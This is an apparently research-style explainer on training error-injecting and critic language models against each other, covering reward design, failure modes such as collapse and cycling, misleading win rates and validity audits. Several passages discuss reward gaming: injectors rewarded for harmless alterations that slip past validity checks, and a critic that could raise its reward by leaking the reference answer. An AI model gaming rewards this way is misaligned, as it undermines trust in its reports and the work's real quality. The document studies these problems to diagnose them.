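# Diagnosing instability when error injectors and critics are trained against each other

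## The injector, the critic and the ways their training goes wrong

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a mathematical solution or a program, and either points out a mistake or reports that there is none. One way to train a critic is against an injector, a second model that inserts a mistake into correct work. Both are usually large language models. The critic earns reward when it catches the mistake, and the injector earns reward when it doesn't. This is meant to make each model improve in response to the other, but training can go wrong in several ways. The injector can settle on a few kinds of mistake, the two models can cycle through the same strategies without improving, and the critic can become good at spotting the injector's mistakes but not those from other sources.

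Few groups have published work on training loops of exactly this kind, and their runs are short. Part of the evidence therefore comes from similar systems, mostly ones in which one model plants bugs in software and another repairs them.

### Why anyone inserts errors on purpose

Training a critic requires flawed work with reliable labels showing where the flaws are, and such labels are scarce. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for this shortage in mathematics. Finding a strong model's errors requires experts, their labels become outdated once a newer model makes different errors, and individual solution steps, unlike final results, have no answer key. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage in *Hallucination Self-Play* when checking whether a model's answer is faithful to its source document.

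An inserted flaw avoids the problem, because whoever inserted it knows where it is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in code review. Many unedited answers contain no severe flaw, so a critic learns little from them. People comparing critiques also struggle to notice important problems that the critiques have missed. A description of the inserted bug gives them something definite to check, though inserted bugs differ from the ones models produce on their own.

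Training the injector alongside the critic can work better than using a fixed injector, whose mistakes soon become too easy. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches with a small model, using the critic's average score on a benchmark of eleven error-detection tasks. Against a fixed injector, the score rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round of training, then fell to 73.6 in the second. Against an injector that trained alongside it, the critic reached 84.4.

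### One round of the loop

A process reward model is a critic that scores a solution step by step. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) contains a problem that makes a good running example. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on its faces. If the first roll is odd, every odd number on the die doubles; if it is even, every even number halves. What is the probability that the second roll is a 2?

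1. Two of the six faces are odd, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3.
2. After an odd roll the faces read 2, 2, 4, 6, 6, 8, and a 2 comes up with probability 1/3.
3. After an even roll the faces read 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, and a 2 comes up with probability 1/6.
4. The total is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

A round starts from a correct solution like this one. Chen and colleagues have ordinary language models solve problems with known answers, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and pick a random step from each. The injector receives the problem, the earlier steps and the chosen step, and writes an altered version of that step. In the die problem, it might rewrite step 4 as "average the two probabilities: (1/3 + 1/6) / 2 = 1/4". The arithmetic is correct, but the reasoning is wrong because the two cases are not equally likely.

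The altered work then goes through a validity check, which tests whether the alteration makes it wrong. Chen and colleagues have a model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. For programs, the check is a suite of automatic tests. When Yang and colleagues removed their validity check, the injector received the maximum reward for answers that contained no error.

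The valid flaws then go to the critic, mixed with correct items so that it can't win every game by flagging everything. Juneja and colleagues use half correct steps and half altered ones.

Rewards depend on the critic's verdicts, and both models train by reinforcement learning. A rule scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so nobody has to supply the ideal output. Training schedules vary. Chen and colleagues collect a whole round of games before training either model, Yang and colleagues freeze each model while the other trains, and Juneja and colleagues switch between the two every five updates. During training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from one point in training, so that they can later test an old critic against a new injector.

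When the loop works, the flaws get harder to see. On the die problem, Juneja and colleagues' injector first miscounted the odd faces (three instead of two). Later it misread the rule and doubled every number on the die, and by update 3,000 it had arrived at the false average. This is one hand-picked problem, but it shows why kinds of flaw are hard to count. The miscount, carried through to the end, gives the same answer as the false average, 1/4, because both give the two cases equal weight. The last flaw is arguably a better-hidden version of the first, so the two could be counted as one kind or two.

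### What the rewards pay for

The simplest reward is zero-sum. If the critic misses a valid flaw, the injector gets +1 and the critic −1; if the critic catches it, the signs swap. Chen and colleagues use this rule and also give the injector −1 for an invalid flaw. Variants soften the zero-sum rule. Juneja and colleagues give the injector 0 for a valid flaw that the critic catches and keep the −1 for when the injector's step is still correct. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) keeps the injector and critic opposed but also rewards the critic when its diagnosis leads to a successful correction.

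Under a zero-sum reward, the injector scores highest with flaws that the critic never catches, and the critic may learn nothing from them. A common training algorithm has the critic judge the same item several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average and the update is zero.

The alternative is to pay for intermediate difficulty. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to plant bugs and to fix them. Let s be the share of repair attempts that succeed. The reward for planting a bug is then:

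- −1 if the bug fails the validity check;
- −α if s is 0 or 1, with α set to 0.8;
- 1 − (1 + α)s for anything in between.

With eight attempts, a bug that one attempt fixes gets a reward of 0.775, a bug that four fix gets 0.1, and a bug that none fix gets -0.8. Yang and colleagues apply the idea to a critic. They collect ten verdicts per flaw, and the injector's reward is 1 minus the share that catch the flaw, or 0 if none do. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), which also pairs a bug generator with a fixer, gives full reward whenever the fixer's success rate falls within a middle band.

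It is unclear how much rewarding the injector for difficulty helps. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only validity, and the resulting model repaired software almost as well. They suspect that the difficulty reward, a single noisy number, gives the injector too little information about what makes a bug hard.

### Four ways to fail

In a *collapse*, the injector's output shrinks to a few kinds of flaw. The critic gets very good at those and stops improving on the rest, or forgets them, so it misses other kinds of errors once it is in use. Rewarding intermediate difficulty does not prevent this. In a thought experiment, Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" injector that sets only long multiplications. By adjusting the number of digits, it can keep the difficulty at the most rewarded level forever. They saw something similar in practice. When told to introduce bugs without further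 guidance, their model mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned least from them. Better instructions helped, so training may not have been the main cause.

Juneja and colleagues offer a proof that their injector cannot collapse, because a penalty for diverging from the starting model leaves every possible output with a non-zero probability. This only rules out a probability of exactly zero, so an injector that writes false averages 99.9% of the time would still satisfy the proof.

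*Drift* can happen even when the flaws stay varied. The flaws move away from natural errors, the mistakes that people and models make while trying to do the task correctly. The critic overfits to the injector's habits, and its gains do not carry over to real work. A validity check doesn't prevent this, because it confirms only that something is wrong, not that anyone would plausibly write it. Choi and colleagues observed drift in a similar loop for bug fixing. The fixer kept improving on generated bugs, but its results on realistic bugs rose early and later fell, most of all on human-written bugs. When they rewarded the generator for resembling a small set of reference bugs and added those bugs to the fixer's training, the average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the plain loop. *ATGen* (2025), on models that write tests for buggy code, raises the same concern about learning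 to detect artificial flaws.

Some of the distance may be there from the start. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment without an adversary, in which a fifth of the training solutions contained errors based on mistakes that similar models made. The trained models still did not learn to correct themselves.

*Imbalance* means that one side wins so often that neither learns much. If the critic catches nearly everything, the injector gets the same bad score whatever it writes, so the score doesn't show it how to improve, and the critic only practises what it can already do. Chen and colleagues' critic lost accuracy after a round against an injector that seldom won. If the injector nearly always wins, the critic gets no usable signal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language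 Models through Self-playing Game*, saw mild imbalance in a related game, where one model invents false errors in a correct solution and the solver has to defend it. One round of training gave the solver little or no gain, which they attributed to the weakness of its first opponent.

The remaining failure is *cycling*, in which both models keep changing but return to earlier strategies instead of improving. Suppose the injector mostly inserts arithmetic slips until the critic learns to catch them, then switches to misread conditions. The critic now trains on misread conditions and gets worse at catching arithmetic slips, so the injector can succeed with them again. Cycling wastes training and leaves the critic with a blind spot that depends on when training stops. The evidence for cycling in injector-critic loops is mostly theoretical. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds and Yang and colleagues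 at most three, too few to observe a strategy disappearing and returning.

### Why a fixed data set is safer

In ordinary training, the critic's parameters φ change to reduce its error L(φ, D) on a fixed data set D. If D contains arithmetic slips at the start, it still contains them at the end, so the critic's error rises if it forgets how to catch them. D can be narrow or unrealistic, and the critic can overfit to it. But training does not make D narrower, and trainers can detect overfitting by testing the critic on held-out data, which they never train on.

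In the loop, the data depend on the injector's settings θ, so the critic reduces L(φ, D(θ)) while θ is also changing. Nothing penalises the critic for forgetting a flaw that the injector has stopped writing, and nothing keeps D(θ) close to natural errors unless the trainers add a constraint that does. The meaning of the critic's score also changes, because 80% against last week's injector and 80% against this week's are measured on different data.

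A toy game shows how two learners can both follow their own interest and get nowhere. Give the injector one dial, x, positive when it favours arithmetic slips and negative when it favours misread conditions. Give the critic a dial y for which of the two it looks for harder. The critic scores xy and the injector −xy, and each takes a small step of size η in the direction that raises its own score:

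x → x − ηy, y → y + ηx

The balanced point is x = y = 0, but each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². The pair circles the balanced point and moves slowly away from it.

Juneja and colleagues use two remedies. They keep flaws from past injectors in the critic's training mix, and they damp the rotation with an update rule that takes the previous step's direction into account. Without that update rule, the average accuracy of a model solving problems under the critic's guidance fell from 85.2% to 79.2%. The drop fits the theory but does not show that the models were cycling. Juneja and colleagues prove that the damped rule converges under certain mathematical conditions, but say they do not claim to have found the equilibrium in a real network.

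### Five measurements

Every loop produces an in-loop win rate without extra measurement. The injector's win rate is the share of valid injected flaws that the current critic misses, and the critic's is the share it catches. The win rate is most useful for detecting imbalance between the two. A steady middling value can occur during healthy progress, but also during collapse, drift or cycling, so distinguishing them requires other measurements.

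| Measurement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Validity audit, with the critic's false alarm rate (the share of correct items it wrongly flags) | Are the injected flaws real, and is the critic catching more or merely flagging more? |
| Variety of injected flaws | How many kinds of flaw does the injector still write? |
| Catch rate (the share of flawed items the critic flags) on a fixed set of natural errors | Is the critic getting better at mistakes that nobody planted? |
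| Cross-checkpoint table, with every saved critic against every saved injector | Do later critics still catch what earlier injectors wrote? |
| Elo-style rating, one number per checkpoint, fitted so that differences predict who wins | Are the models getting stronger overall, and can a single number describe their strength? |

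## Why win rates inside the loop mislead

An in-loop win rate compares two models that are both changing. It measures the gap between them, and that gap can stay the same while both improve or while neither does. A simple formula makes this precise. Give the critic a skill c and the injector a skill a, and suppose that the critic catches a valid flaw with probability

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − a)))

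When the critic and the injector are equally skilled, the critic catches 50% of flaws. A critic one unit ahead catches 73%, and one two units ahead catches 88%. The catch rate depends only on the difference in skill, c − a, so raising both skills by the same amount doesn't change it.

Suppose the critic catches 50% of flaws in every logged round. Both models may have climbed from skill 0 to skill 3, which is what the trainers want, or both may have stayed at 0. They may also be cycling, in which case the critic has no single skill level, because the kinds of flaw it is good at catching depend on what it trained on last.

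A changing win rate is hardly easier to interpret than a steady one. If the catch rate rises from 50% to 73%, the skill gap between the critic and the injector has grown by one unit. The critic could have gained one unit, the injector could have lost one, or the critic could have gained three while the injector gained two.

### A cycle that looks like progress

In the earlier cycle between arithmetic slips and misread conditions, suppose the critic catches 90% of the kind of flaw it last trained on and 40% of any other kind. Once the critic has adapted to slips, the injector wins only 10% of games with them but would win 60% with misread conditions, so it switches.

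| Round | Injector writes | Catch rate at start of round | Catch rate at end of round | Average over both kinds at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic slips | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | Misread conditions | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 3 | Arithmetic slips | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 4 | Misread conditions | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The last column never changes, but the training log doesn't include it. The log has only the two middle columns of percentages, which form a steady saw-tooth. This can look like an arms race in which the injector finds a weakness, the critic repairs it, and the injector finds another.

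A real arms race could produce the same log. Suppose the injector introduces a new kind of flaw each round and the critic still detects the old ones. After four rounds, that critic catches 90% of the flaws of each kind. The cycling critic, tested on the same four kinds, catches 90% of one kind and 40% of each of the other three, an average of 52.5%.

Averaging over each round can also hide the cycle completely. If the critic needs four fifths of each round to adapt, its average catch rate over a round is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%, and a trainer who plots one average per round sees a flat line. To tell the two critics apart, the trainer would have to test the final critic on flaws from round 1, which requires saving old flaws or old checkpoints.

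These numbers are invented, but similar cycles occur in competitive coevolution, an older method in which two populations evolve by selection against each other. Simione and Nolfi (2019) call it local progress when competitors improve against their current opponents, historical progress when they also improve against past ones, and global progress when they improve against new ones. An in-loop win rate measures local progress at best. They report that coevolution experiments most often produce cycles in which similar strategies disappear and return repeatedly. Language models start with far more knowledge and learn differently, so these results are a reason to check for cycling but don't show that any particular loop has it.

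### Win rates from a real loop

The most informative published win rates come from Chen and colleagues, who tested several injectors against more than one critic. The injector and critic both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and learned their roles from worked examples before playing any games. The injector had 13,000 examples of correct steps turned into incorrect ones, with GPT-4 choosing one of five error types and explaining the change. The critic had 21,800 short critiques of steps that people had labelled correct or incorrect. This section refers to these starting versions as injector 0 and critic 0.

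Three other models wrote the original solutions for the games, mostly to problems of medium difficulty for the model solving them. The games used the strict validity check described earlier, which accepts a flaw only if no completion from the altered step reaches the right answer. The critic judged each valid flaw four times, so that one flaw could produce both a correct verdict to reward and an incorrect one to penalize.

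In the first round, the critic trained on 6,400 examples, half correct verdicts and half incorrect. The injector trained on 6,000, split equally among invalid flaws, valid flaws the critic caught, and valid flaws it missed. This produced injector 1 and critic 1.

Chen and colleagues measured real progress with ProcessBench, a benchmark of model-written solutions in which people have marked the errors. Their version has 3,400 steps, half correct and half incorrect, so a critic cannot raise its score just by flagging more steps. Critic 0 scored 70.8% and critic 1 scored 76.8%.

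They also published the following rates, where injector 2 is the product of a second round.

| Injector | Share of alterations that are valid | Win rate against critic 0 | Win rate against critic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector 0 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| Injector 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| Injector 2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |

The injector improved, raising its win rate against critic 0 from 20.6% to 32.5%, but the critic improved more. A loop that always pairs the newest models would have logged 20.6% for the first round and 13.2% for the second, and a reader might conclude from those two numbers alone that the injector had got worse.

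Converting the rates in the same table into skill gaps tests the skill formula. Injector 1 is 0.62 units better than injector 0 against critic 0, but only 0.10 units better against critic 1. If each model had a single skill level, the two gaps would be equal. Most of what injector 1 learned seems to work only on critic 0, the one critic it had played. This reading is tentative because Chen and colleagues do not report how many flaws each rate is based on. With fewer than about 400 per rate, a discrepancy of this size could be due to chance.

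### The second round that failed

For round 2, Chen and colleagues first paired the newest models, and injector 1 beat critic 1 in only 13.2% of games. They then trained the critic on a mix of this data and the round 1 data, and its ProcessBench accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, not far above critic 0's accuracy.

Injector 1 was then paired with the older critic 0 and beat it 32.5% of the time. This gave 6,800 new examples for the critic. Training on the data from both rounds produced critic 2, which was 77.7% accurate.

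The failure looks real. A fall of 4.8 points is more than four times the expected sampling error with 3,400 test steps. The critic's accuracy also fell in a simpler version of the training, which did not pair right and wrong verdicts on the same flaw, from 75.0% after the first round to 71.6% after the second. It is unknown how much these scores would vary if someone repeated the training from scratch.

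The explanation is much less certain. Chen and colleagues write that the drop is "possibly due to overfitting" and that such an unbalanced game might prevent the critic from learning anything new. Imbalance alone doesn't account for the drop. If the critic had learned nothing, its accuracy should have stayed at 76.8%. The first round was also lopsided, with the injector winning 20.6% of games, yet accuracy rose by six points. If games become harmful below some injector win rate, that threshold would have to lie between 13% and 21%, and two rounds are not enough to establish that one exists.

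Both versions of round 2 used flaws from injector 1. They differed in which critic's verdicts went into the training data, and this could matter for reasons other than balance.

The starting checkpoint is one possible confound. To make critic 2, Chen and colleagues went back to critic 0 and trained it on both rounds of data, as their released code confirms. They do not say which checkpoint they started from in the failed version. If it was critic 1, the critic trained on the round 1 data twice, which could cause overfitting regardless of the win rate.

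Label errors are another possible explanation. The training recipe requires as many wrong verdicts as right ones, and critic 1 makes fewer mistakes than critic 0. If the validity check sometimes passes a harmless alteration, a critic that correctly accepts it gets marked wrong. As the critic improves, these bad labels make up a larger share of its supposed mistakes, and training on them would make it worse. Nobody has tested whether this happened. A useful experiment would keep the starting checkpoint and the amount of data fixed and vary only how often the injector wins.

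The successful version is also less of an arms race than it appears. Critic 0 played in every game that supplied training data, in both rounds, and critic 1 contributed nothing to the final models. The improvement from 76.8% to 77.7% is about as large as the sampling error, although critic 2 also scored higher than critic 1 on two other benchmarks (75.8% against 72.8%, and 60.5% against 58.8%). The experiment gives good evidence that the first round helped and that one way of running the second round hurt, but weaker evidence that a balanced second round adds anything.

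### Was the second injector stronger?

Chen and colleagues say the injectors improved from round to round, citing a rise in win rate against critic 0 from 20.6% for injector 0 to 30.3% for injector 2. This comparison leaves out injector 1, which won 32.5%. Injector 2 therefore did slightly worse than injector 1 on this measure, even though all the games injector 2 learned from were against critic 0.

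The difference is too small to call a decline. Distinguishing 30.3% from 32.5% with any confidence would take roughly 3,400 flaws from each injector. Against critic 1, injector 2 did slightly better than injector 1 (14.8% against 13.2%), but that difference is also small. As far as anyone can tell, the second round did not make the injector's valid flaws harder to catch.

Multiplying the share of valid alterations by the win rate gives the share of all attempts that both break the solution and fool critic 0. That share was 4.4% for injector 0, 8.3% for injector 1 and 10.2% for injector 2. The first round improved validity a little and deception a lot. The whole gain in the second round came from validity, which a win rate computed only over valid alterations doesn't measure. Validity and deception may even conflict, since an alteration drastic enough to ruin every completion is probably easier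 to notice.

### Choosing a checkpoint by how well it deceives

In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, one model with 4 billion parameters plays both roles, using a different prompt for each. The injector writes a flawed solution, the critic writes a diagnosis, and a separate model that is not being trained uses the diagnosis to try to correct the solution. After a 600-step run, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest correction success, which they describe as the most deceptive model.

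Low correction success is equally consistent with an injector that has learned to write subtle flaws and a critic whose diagnoses have got worse. Because both roles share the same parameters, training one could damage the other. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest correction success also favours checkpoints that scored low by luck. It is a strange choice for someone who wants a good critic, because the critic's advice helped least at that point in the run.

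*Hide and Seek with LLMs* reports as its main result an improvement of 16.8 to 31.4 percentage points over baselines such as GPT-4o. The trained injector wrote flawed solutions to problems from three test sets, and five models tried to correct them, first with their own diagnoses and then with the trained critic's. GPT-4o corrected 35.6% with its own diagnoses and 67.0% with the critic's. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 53.2% and 70.0%.

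The critic had trained against this injector throughout, while the five models had never seen the flaws it inserts. A critic that had learned only the injector's patterns would have the same advantage over them. Testing the critic on natural errors would show whether it had learned more than that, but both of the paper's experiments use flaws from trained injectors.

The critic sees the reference answer while it writes its diagnosis, and part of its reward depends on whether the correction succeeds. It could therefore increase its reward by including the right answer in the diagnosis, without getting any better at finding errors. The paper's formatting rules may limit this, but we can't rule it out from correction success alone.

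The evidence about the injector is better. On one of the test sets, the same five outside models tried to correct flawed solutions from three injectors. They failed on 56% of those from the adversarially trained injector, 39% from one trained to fool a fixed scoring model, and 27% from one trained with no opponent. None of the five models took part in the training, so the three rates can be compared with each other, unlike in-loop rates. The choice of checkpoint probably inflates the 56%, but it is unlikely to explain such a wide gap alone.

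### Reading collapse from a discriminator's accuracy

A related system shows how tempting it is to draw conclusions from a saw-tooth pattern. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator trained to write artificial training data for argument mining, the task of finding claims, premises and the links between them in a text. Its opponent, a discriminator, sees one real example and three artificial ones and has to pick the real one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The discriminator looks for signs of artificial origin rather than mistakes, so the system is similar to an injector-critic loop but isn't one.

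They recorded the discriminator's accuracy before and after it trained in each round.

| Data set | After initial training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 69.1% | 55.0% → 80.0% | 63.0% → 86.2% | 67.0% → 88.4% |
| Public comments | 76.4% | 48.4% → 81.2% | 58.1% → 83.7% | 66.3% → 85.6% |
| Student essays | 82.0% | 50.0% → 71.5% | 60.2% → 90.0% | 64.3% → 79.5% |

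The discriminator's accuracy drops each time the generator updates and recovers when the discriminator trains. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against collapse. They argue that if the generator had settled on a few repetitive patterns, the discriminator should recognise its output more easily, and accuracy would not keep falling.

That argument works for a generator that settles on one pattern but fails for one that keeps moving between narrow patterns. The discriminator's accuracy falls with each new pattern, training restores it, and the generator moves on. This is the saw-tooth from the invented example, in which the injector wrote only one kind of flaw at a time.

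The table contains some evidence against the simplest cycle, in which the discriminator forgets everything between rounds. If that were happening, its accuracy at the start of each round would stay level, but it rises on all three data sets, for instance from 55.0% to 63.0% to 67.0% on medical abstracts. So the discriminator seems to retain something useful. But the same rise means that each generator update is less difficult for the discriminator than the one before, as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the output were becoming repetitive. The data therefore fit either a discriminator that is learning general lessons or a generator whose output is becoming less varied.

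On student essays, the discriminator's accuracy at the end of each stage goes from 82.0% to 71.5%, then 90.0%, then 79.5%. This contradicts the paper's claim that the discriminator consistently recovers and improves further after each round of training.

The paper's conclusion may still be right. The generator works from a different real example each time and is penalized for copying it, which makes a severe collapse less likely. In separate checks, its output had varied argument structures, and models trained with the artificial data did better on real texts. When only 5% of the real training data was used, adding the artificial data raised one model's average score on student essays from 45.2 to 53.3. These results are much more direct evidence of variety and usefulness than the discriminator's accuracy.

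### What the win rate is good for

Trainers should still watch the win rate, because it reveals imbalance sooner than anything else. Extreme values are a problem whatever their cause, because the win-or-lose part of the reward gives no signal when the critic's verdicts on a flaw all agree. If the critic gives eight verdicts per flaw and catches every flaw with the same probability p, the chance that all eight agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 50%, about 32% at critic 1's catch rate of 86.8%, and 92% when p is 99%. When the win rate is heading toward an extreme, a trainer can look for a better-matched opponent among the saved checkpoints.

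A middling win rate does not guarantee a useful signal. If the critic always catches half of the flaws and never catches the other half, the win rate is exactly 50%, but every group of verdicts is unanimous. The trainer therefore needs to log how much rewards vary within each group, as well as the average.

Even that figure can mislead when the reward has several parts. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, the reward includes terms for length and format, and the training algorithm divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When all the verdicts in a group agree, the rewards may differ only because of small differences in length, and dividing by the resulting small standard deviation magnifies those differences into a full-sized update.

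The argument-mining system may have a more basic version of this problem. In the algorithm as Zhang and colleagues write it, the discriminator gives the same reward to all three artificial texts in a group. Only the copying penalty differs between them, so the discriminator's reward cancels when the algorithm compares each text with the group. Zhang and colleagues report that rewards kept varying throughout training, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.38, and regard this as a sign of stability. But unless their code groups the texts differently, the variation that drives the updates reflects the copying penalty rather than realism. Logging each part of the reward separately would show whether this is happening.

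A jump in the win rate to nearly 0% or 100% within a few updates often means that something has broken. For example, a model may no longer produce output in the required format. But some breakdowns barely affect the win rate. When Chen and colleagues trained an injector without counting invalid flaws as failures, the share of its alterations that were valid fell by nearly half, from 21.5% before training to 12.1%. Its win rate against critic 0 barely changed, going from 20.6% to 19.6%.

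## Checking that injected flaws are real and that the critic is not just flagging more

A critic may miss an injected flaw because the flaw was well hidden or because the injection did not make the work wrong. If the critic starts catching more flaws, it may have become better at telling flawed work from correct work, or it may be flagging more of everything. Invalid flaws and indiscriminate flagging both distort all the later measurements, which rely on the same labels and verdicts.

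### What each validity check gets wrong

| Check | Harmless alterations it can accept | Real flaws it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Edits that break an over-strict or unreliable test | Bugs that no test covers |
| Repeated completion by a solver | True but unhelpful steps from which the solver never recovers | Errors that the solver repairs, or that don't affect the answer |
| Judge model | Correct work that looks wrong to the judge | Errors that the judge misses |
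| Human audit | Correct work that the reviewer misunderstands | Errors that the reviewer lacks the skill or time to find |

Unit tests are small programs that each compare one piece of a program's behaviour with the expected result. Choi and colleagues accept a bug if the program still runs and fails at least one test. Wei and colleagues are stricter, requiring that a minimum number of tests pass before the change and fail after it, and that the bug span a minimum number of files. They also undo the change in one file at a time, and each time at least one failing test has to pass again, so the injector can't pad a simple bug with irrelevant edits. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains a bug injector alongside a model that repairs the bugs, also requires a designated set of other tests to keep passing, which stops the injector from simply wrecking the program.

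A judge model needs neither tests nor an answer key. Chen and colleagues avoided judges because of their biases, but *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence for them. Critics trained on a judge's labels did better on ProcessBench than critics trained on labels from repeated completion, and those trained on human labels did best, with the least data. Those labels were for natural errors, though, whereas an injector adapts to the judge. If the judge marks correct work as flawed and the critic rightly accepts it, the injector is rewarded, so training makes such cases more common.

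Strong judges make many mistakes on hard material. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs that experts had labelled. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones. The researchers deliberately chose hard proofs, keeping those on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, but training can also push an injector toward such cases.

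Items labelled correct can also be wrong, so some of a critic's apparent false alarms are correct. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic claimed a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique marked answers rated flawless down that far only 6% of the time.

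### The solver rule

For mathematics, Chen and colleagues require at least 75% of completions to succeed from the original step and none to succeed from the altered one. The first condition excludes problems the solver would have failed anyway, and the second excludes alterations that only sometimes cause failure.

The rule measures whether a step ruins the solver's chances, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong. In the die problem, suppose the injector alters step 2 so that the 3 doubles to 5 instead of 6. The step is now false, but the number of 2s on the die hasn't changed, so completions still reach 2/9 and the rule rejects a real flaw. In an ordinary solution, the same slip would count as correct because the final answer is right, and a critic that flagged it would lose a point. Or suppose the injector replaces step 3 with "after an even roll, no face is higher than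 4", which is true but useless. If a weak solver then fails every time, the rule accepts a flaw that doesn't exist.

Luck matters less, though how much it matters depends on the number of completions, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If an alteration is harmless and the solver succeeds half the time from either step, the pair passes about 2% of the time with four completions from each step and less than 0.1% with eight. More completions also make the rule reject more real flaws. If the solver repairs a flaw in 20% of attempts, the altered step has a 41% chance of meeting its condition with four completions and 17% with eight.

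Research on natural errors suggests that completion labels are noisy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with completion labels, in which a step counted as correct if at least one completion succeeded. With seven different solvers, the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Discounting completions that explicitly corrected the step raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. Chen and colleagues' labels are probably better, because their 75% condition removes many problems that are too hard for the solver.

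*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that completion tends to mark correct steps as wrong on problems the solver rarely gets right. It also misses real errors on problems that a strong solver finds easy, because the solver repairs them along the way. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) adds that models that reconsider their own work make this second problem worse. Changing the solver in the middle of a run would therefore change which flaws count as valid, and the trainer could mistake that for a change in the injector.

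Injector 0's 21.5% pass rate is best read as the share of its alterations that met a strict test. The share that were actually wrong could be much higher.

### Training without the solver's reward

The validity check also affects what the injector learns. Chen and colleagues showed this by training another version of injector 1 only on valid flaws, so that failed alterations no longer counted as losses.

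Only 12.1% of this injector's alterations passed the check, less than half the share for the ordinary injector 1. About 2.4% of its attempts were both valid and successful against critic 0, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary injector.

The drop is surprising at first, because training never rewarded harmless alterations. My best guess is that the injector generalises from small errors to smaller ones. If slight changes fool the critic more often, training would favour slighter changes until many were no longer errors.

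Others may have been real errors small enough for the solver to repair. A human audit of the rejected alterations could distinguish the two cases, which the 12.1% figure can't do.

### How bad labels shift a catch rate

Suppose 10% of the accepted flaws are harmless. A critic catches 80% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of correct work, including the harmless alterations. Its measured catch rate is

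0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%

Suppose 10% of injected flaws are not real, meaning the work is still correct, and a critic's score is the share of injected samples it flags. A perfect critic would score 90%. A critic that catches 80% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of correct work would score 73%. A second critic that catches the same share of real flaws but wrongly flags 40% of correct work would score 76%, even though it is worse.

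Harmless alterations that pass the check distort the injector's wins more. Out of 100 alterations accepted as flaws, the first critic misses 18 real flaws and 9 harmless alterations, so a third of the wins are spurious. A harmless alteration that passes the check wins 90% of the time and a real flaw wins 20%, so training strongly rewards the injector for finding gaps in the check. If the harmless share grows to 30%, the measured catch rate drops to 59% although the critic hasn't changed. A trainer would probably conclude that the injector had become more deceptive.

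If an audit finds that a share b of the injected alterations are harmless, and f is the critic's false alarm rate, the trainer can recover the true catch rate from the measured rate m as (m − bf) / (1 − b). This assumes the critic flags harmless alterations as often as other correct work, which may not hold because they can look odd.

Training on very bad labels can do more harm than not training. *RLAC* (2025) describes a related game in which a generator writes biographies, a critic names a fact that is probably wrong, and an external checker decides whether it is wrong. Training raised the generator's factual accuracy from 0.619 to 0.817 with a working checker, but lowered it to 0.607 when random verdicts replaced the checker's. Random verdicts are an extreme case, and training still helped with an imperfect checker in the paper's coding experiments.

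### Auditing the labels

An audit along these lines would estimate the harmless share:

1. From each audited checkpoint, draw 100 accepted flaws that the critic missed and 100 that it caught. If 10% of a group turn out to be harmless, the 95% margin of error for that group is about 6 points either way. Weighting the groups by the win rate gives the overall share.
2. Add 100 items labelled correct and 50 alterations that the check rejected, and shuffle everything together.
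3. Have two people label each item independently, without knowing its source, its label or the critic's verdict. Let them answer "can't tell".
4. Then show them the supposed flaw and ask again. A third person settles disagreements.

The second look matters because people miss subtle flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers comparing critiques agreed more often when they had a description of the bug. The blind look comes first so that the description can't bias reviewers toward seeing a problem. Nobody should review flaws they inserted, because the contractors in that project tended to overrate their own critiques.

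Reviewers should also back up a verdict of "wrong" with something another person can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) similarly counts a critique only if it comes with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test. For the false average in the die problem, the witness is that the two cases have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

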